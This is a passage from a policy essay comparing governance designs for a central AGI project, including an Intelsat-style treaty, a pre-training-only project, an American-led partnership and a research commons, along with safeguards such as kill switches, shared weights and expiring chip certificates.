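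The United States got these favourable terms quickly by promising to renegotiate them. Intelsat's network reached every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. The renegotiated agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the US share of the vote at 40% and ended COMSAT's management after a transition. Intelsat later lost business to domestic and regional satellites and to fibre-optic cables, and its members privatised it in 2001.

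Intelsat shows that a dominant country will sometimes join a body that later takes away its majority. But American negotiators expected their technological lead to shrink, so they gave up influence they would probably have lost anyway. Forethought notes that the United States might refuse the same bargain for AI if it expected its lead to grow. Also, no member could have used communication satellites to overpower the others. Intelsat is therefore good evidence that such a body can be set up quickly, but weak evidence that a country with a growing lead would obey it.

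Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* turns the idea into a draft treaty. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries important to chipmaking: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would hire one or more companies to develop AGI and would own the resulting models. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁷ operations without the project's approval. Countries outside the project would receive a share of the profits and could buy access to some models if they respected the limit. If they didn't, members would cut them out of all AI-related trade. These rules would give the project at least a short monopoly, and so time to slow down.

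The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. The draft reserves 10% for countries that respect the rules and offers 23% to later investors. Votes are proportional to equity, except that companies that invest get none. Ordinary questions need a simple majority, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or whom it should be loyal to, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

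If all the equity carried votes, the United States would need another 14.7 percentage points and five more founders to pass a major decision. The other eight founders together would bring it to 67%, just over the two-thirds required. Any four founders could block a change, so the United States couldn't rewrite the treaty by itself. But the draft also counts enforcing the treaty as a major decision, and the other members would have at most 48% of the votes, so they couldn't vote to enforce it against the United States.

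Objectors would therefore have to rely on hardware. The draft calls for half the computing power to be outside the United States and for the leaders of every founding country to have access to kill switches for the data centres. It also calls for the model weights to be encrypted and divided among the founders, for example by Shamir's secret sharing. In the simplest version, the secret is the point where a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each country knows one other point on the line. Two countries can draw the line and find the secret, but one country alone learns nothing, and more complicated curves require more countries.

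This protects a stored model better than a running one. Operators normally have to put the weights back together to run the model, and whoever controls the data centre might then be able to copy them. The draft also concedes that the United States might not accept foreign kill switches. Each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those. If ownership matched location, the allies could destroy half the machines and leave the American half running.

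The draft's author still leans towards an international project but is now more hesitant. The speed-up from AI research might be fairly modest, and ordinary commercial incentives might be enough to make AI do what its developers intend. Forethought, in its history of Intelsat, also leaves open whether anyone could enforce such commitments once one member had a decisive advantage.

### A project confined to pre-training

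A central project might be less dangerous if it handled only part of AI development. Forethought, which suggested letting many companies adapt and sell a single project's models, also describes a stricter version. The project would only test models for safety and do the pre-training, the expensive first stage in which models learn from huge amounts of general data. It would have to share models almost as good as its best ones with the companies.

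In a fuller version of this idea, at least six companies would adapt the project's models and sell them to the public. The project itself could not sell to the public, charge monopoly prices, or use its AI for lobbying. No other Western project could pre-train larger models, so the Western race to build them would end. The proposal leaves open who would own the project, although a government would presumably have to enforce its monopoly.

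The limits are less secure than they look. To test for dangerous abilities, the project has to train its models further, and the fuller version also lets it build AI agents to help with its own research. Those agents might then be the best AI researchers in the world, and only a rule would stop the project from giving them other work. The companies that depended on its models would notice at once if it stopped delivering them, and they could afford to sue. But if it secretly kept a better model for itself, they might notice only that the latest one they received was slightly worse than they had expected.

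These companies would still have the models they had already received. To limit any leading project's advantage, Forethought suggests making it sell the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. (Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more hardware.) If effective compute grew fivefold a year, about as fast as hardware use has grown on its own, a tenfold gap would equal:

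log 10 / log 5 = 1.4 years of progress

In the most extreme scenario Forethought describes, algorithms alone improve 100,000-fold in a year. At that rate, a tenfold gap would take about ten weeks to close, although a project that far ahead might do a great deal in that time.

The project could refuse to sell the next model, but it couldn't take back weights that others had already copied. Objectors with copies would have working AI that they could use without the project's permission, which neither a vote nor a contract can give them. But a mistaken release couldn't be undone either, so sharing weights works only for models without dangerous abilities.

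### An American-led partnership

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests that the United States could develop frontier AI together with allied governments and companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and Anthropic. The partners would share the cost, which could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. They would begin with a pilot and increase their investment with each generation of models. The main data centres would be in the United States, under American security.

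If this went well, chipmakers might sell their newest chips only to the partnership for a time. That would reduce the frontier from perhaps four projects to one, which Belfield acknowledges would concentrate power further. A company or public agency in each member country could receive the model's weights under licence, adapt the model and sell access. Belfield compares this to an enrichment plant that supplies fuel to many power stations, with inspectors checking that nobody diverts any. The partnership would still have the security of a single project and, if its lead were large enough, time to be careful.

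Belfield expects the United States to make the final decisions after informing and consulting its allies. The allies could complain or leave, but they probably wouldn't have a vote. The model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies help pay for the aircraft and some of their companies help build it. The United States makes the final decisions there too. In 2019 it expelled Turkey, whose companies made parts for the plane, for buying a Russian air defence system.

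The partners would be good at noticing broken rules because they would have to share information about when a training run would start, how long it would last and how much computing power it would use. By contrast, very few members of Congress knew about the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. A president would find it hard to plan a surprise attack with the new AI if several governments and companies had to agree to it first.

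At the start, the allies could also back their objections by threatening to withhold supplies. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that the most advanced chip factories need, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the best AI chips. But as Forethought points out, the United States may stop depending on these suppliers once it owns enough chips to develop AGI. An ally that threatened to leave after that would have much less leverage. Belfield also doubts that the allies could easily continue alone, partly because several of them rely on American military protection.

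Belfield ranks the partnership above both private and national projects for resisting misuse, but below both for feasibility. The ranking on misuse seems too generous. Allied officials would make misuse harder to hide, but Congress and the courts would still have to stop it, as with a national project. The draft treaty for an Intelsat-style project at least lets four founders block a change to the rules.

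### A research commons

The other designs reorganise the leading developers, whereas Konwinski would leave them as they are and build a "research commons" alongside them. It would give scientists from universities and companies technical support, frontier-scale computing power and access to the best models. Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for it. Konwinski doesn't specify who would own the commons or choose its projects.

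Konwinski hopes to repeat the success of the internet, whose designers published open protocols that anyone could build on without permission. But copying a protocol is free, while training a frontier model costs billions of dollars. Konwinski accepts that the commons would have less money than the largest companies, but hopes this would push its researchers towards new designs and safety methods that those companies overlook.

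The commons would still let a few developers coordinate on safety, so it would preserve whatever benefit comes from having few of them. It would mainly make it more likely that somebody notices a problem. Scientists who had trained large models themselves could recognise a misleading claim, and unlike embedded assessors, they could study models that didn't belong to the company under suspicion. But they would still need developers' permission to use the best closed models, and a developer that wanted to hide something could withdraw that permission.

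Their objection would carry as much weight as expert testimony. That can be enough while a legislature or court is able to act on it, but it wouldn't restrain leaders who had stopped obeying courts. The commons also adds few new dangers as long as it doesn't publish dangerous models, so governments could support it alongside any of the other designs.

### Comparing the objections

The last column of the table assumes that the central body already has a decisive lead and its leaders have decided to drop the rules.

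| Design | Who builds and owns | Who decides | Who gets access | Who might notice | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Global Investment | Companies build; shareholders worldwide own | Company leaders and major shareholders, under the host government's rules | Customers, unless the host government restricts sales | Directors and officials | The host government's police and courts, or foreign keys |
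| Intelsat for AGI | Contractors build; governments and other investors own | The United States alone on ordinary questions | Members, and buyers in countries that respect the rules | The founding governments | Kill switches |
| Pre-training project | One project builds; owner undecided | The project, within a narrow remit | Companies that adapt its models, and their customers | Those companies, if deliveries stop | Weights already shared |
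| Allied partnership | Governments and companies together | The United States, after consulting allies | Licensed bodies in member countries, and their users | Allied officials and companies | Withdrawing chips and staff, with less effect over time |
| Research commons | Scientists build; owner undecided | Undecided | Researchers from many institutions | Independent scientists | Publicity |

In most of these designs, somebody would probably notice if the leaders broke the rules, but stopping them would be harder. Votes, contracts and consultation work only if the leaders still respect them. Kill switches and shared weights can work without the leaders' cooperation, but both can do harm if misused.

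How well kill switches work depends largely on how many countries must act together. Suppose nine countries have one each. In any year, each has a 1% chance of using its switch wrongly, perhaps because of a hacker or a diplomatic quarrel. If the leaders break the rules, each country has a 50% chance of being brave enough to act. The table assumes that the countries decide independently.

| Countries needed to stop the machines | Chance of a wrongful shutdown each year | Chance of stopping leaders who break the rules |
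|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.6% | 99.8% |
| 3 | 0.008% | 91% |
| 6 | Almost zero | 25% |

Bostrom mentions a two-thirds requirement as one possibility, which would mean six of the nine countries. In this example, that requirement prevents almost every wrongful shutdown but also blocks a needed shutdown three times out of four. Requiring three countries seems much better. In reality, allies would watch each other before acting, so they might all hesitate, and a dominant country could threaten the most nervous ones. The switches also wouldn't shut down data centres the leaders had built in secret.

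### Separate authorities and time limits

A central body could also divide power internally. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, argue that some AI systems now act as a fourth centre of power, alongside the people, the state and companies. They borrow from James Madison, who helped design the American constitution so that each part of government could restrain the others. They want independent oversight bodies that can demand documents and testimony, bans on AI deciding matters such as criminal sentences, and public AI infrastructure so that governments and citizens don't depend entirely on companies. They would balance these central powers with competing developers and local rights to refuse AI systems.

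In an AGI project, separate bodies could train the models, test them, approve their release and control the money. The project's leaders then couldn't release a dangerous model without the testers' consent. But leaders who wanted power might keep the model for themselves, so internal uses of the best models and large uses of computing power would also need separate approval.

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues assume a liberal democracy with working courts. An oversight body with a right to see documents still needs someone to enforce that right, and the project's leaders might control the AI that the police use. Separation would help most if the bodies had their own budgets, computers and security staff, and if no one person could dismiss the heads of all of them.

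They would also need good AI of their own. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* recommends that developers share their models' capabilities with several independent groups, and that governments build technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive. Everyone could have the capabilities that are safe to spread, such as analysing budgets or drafting laws. For those that are unsafe to spread, such as some biological research, a legislature's experts and independent auditors could test the model at a secure site without taking a copy.

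If legislators used an AI service that the project ran, the project's leaders could switch it off during a dispute. They could also give legislators a model that was secretly loyal to the leaders, which would be worse than having no model. Legislators would be safer running a slightly older model on their own machines, after their own experts had examined its weights and training data.

Even well-separated authorities could become permanent, so some proposals add a time limit. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what would happen if AI improved itself very quickly. The first project to build AGI would decide whom its systems obeyed and could soon be strong enough to act as a world government. Forethought thinks this possibility favours a temporary arrangement among democratic countries, with a binding promise to renegotiate after a set number of years. By then, people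 would know more and could use advanced AI to help design something better, reducing the danger of lock-in.

Forethought would also fix each country's share of the votes, because a country could otherwise gain votes by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. But fixed shares could become very unfair if populations changed, which is another reason to review them.

The value of a promise to renegotiate depends on the bargaining power of those who want new terms. The draft treaty would last until five years after AGI or until 2045, whichever came first. If the United States gained a decisive lead one year after AGI, it would have four years to strengthen its position before the talks. If the old terms stayed in force when talks failed, any party that preferred them could keep them by refusing every new offer. American negotiators wanted Intelsat's temporary terms to last as long as possible,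 and those terms lasted more than eight years.

*The Digital Gorilla* suggests sunset clauses, which end an authority automatically unless someone renews it. Leaders who no longer obeyed the law could ignore such a clause, but hardware could help enforce it. Belfield describes chips that slow down or stop unless a certificate for their built-in processor is regularly renewed. If several governments had to sign each certificate, the project's leaders would repeatedly need their consent. An ally afraid to press a kill switch might find it easier to delay a signature.

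The certificates would have to expire before the leaders could replace the chips with unlocked ones. If replacing them took two years, renewing the certificates every year might be enough. If advanced AI cut that to three months, yearly renewals would come too late, and inspectors would also have to watch the chip factories. The governments would need to install the locks and agree on the first expiry date while the project still depended on them for chips, money and staff.
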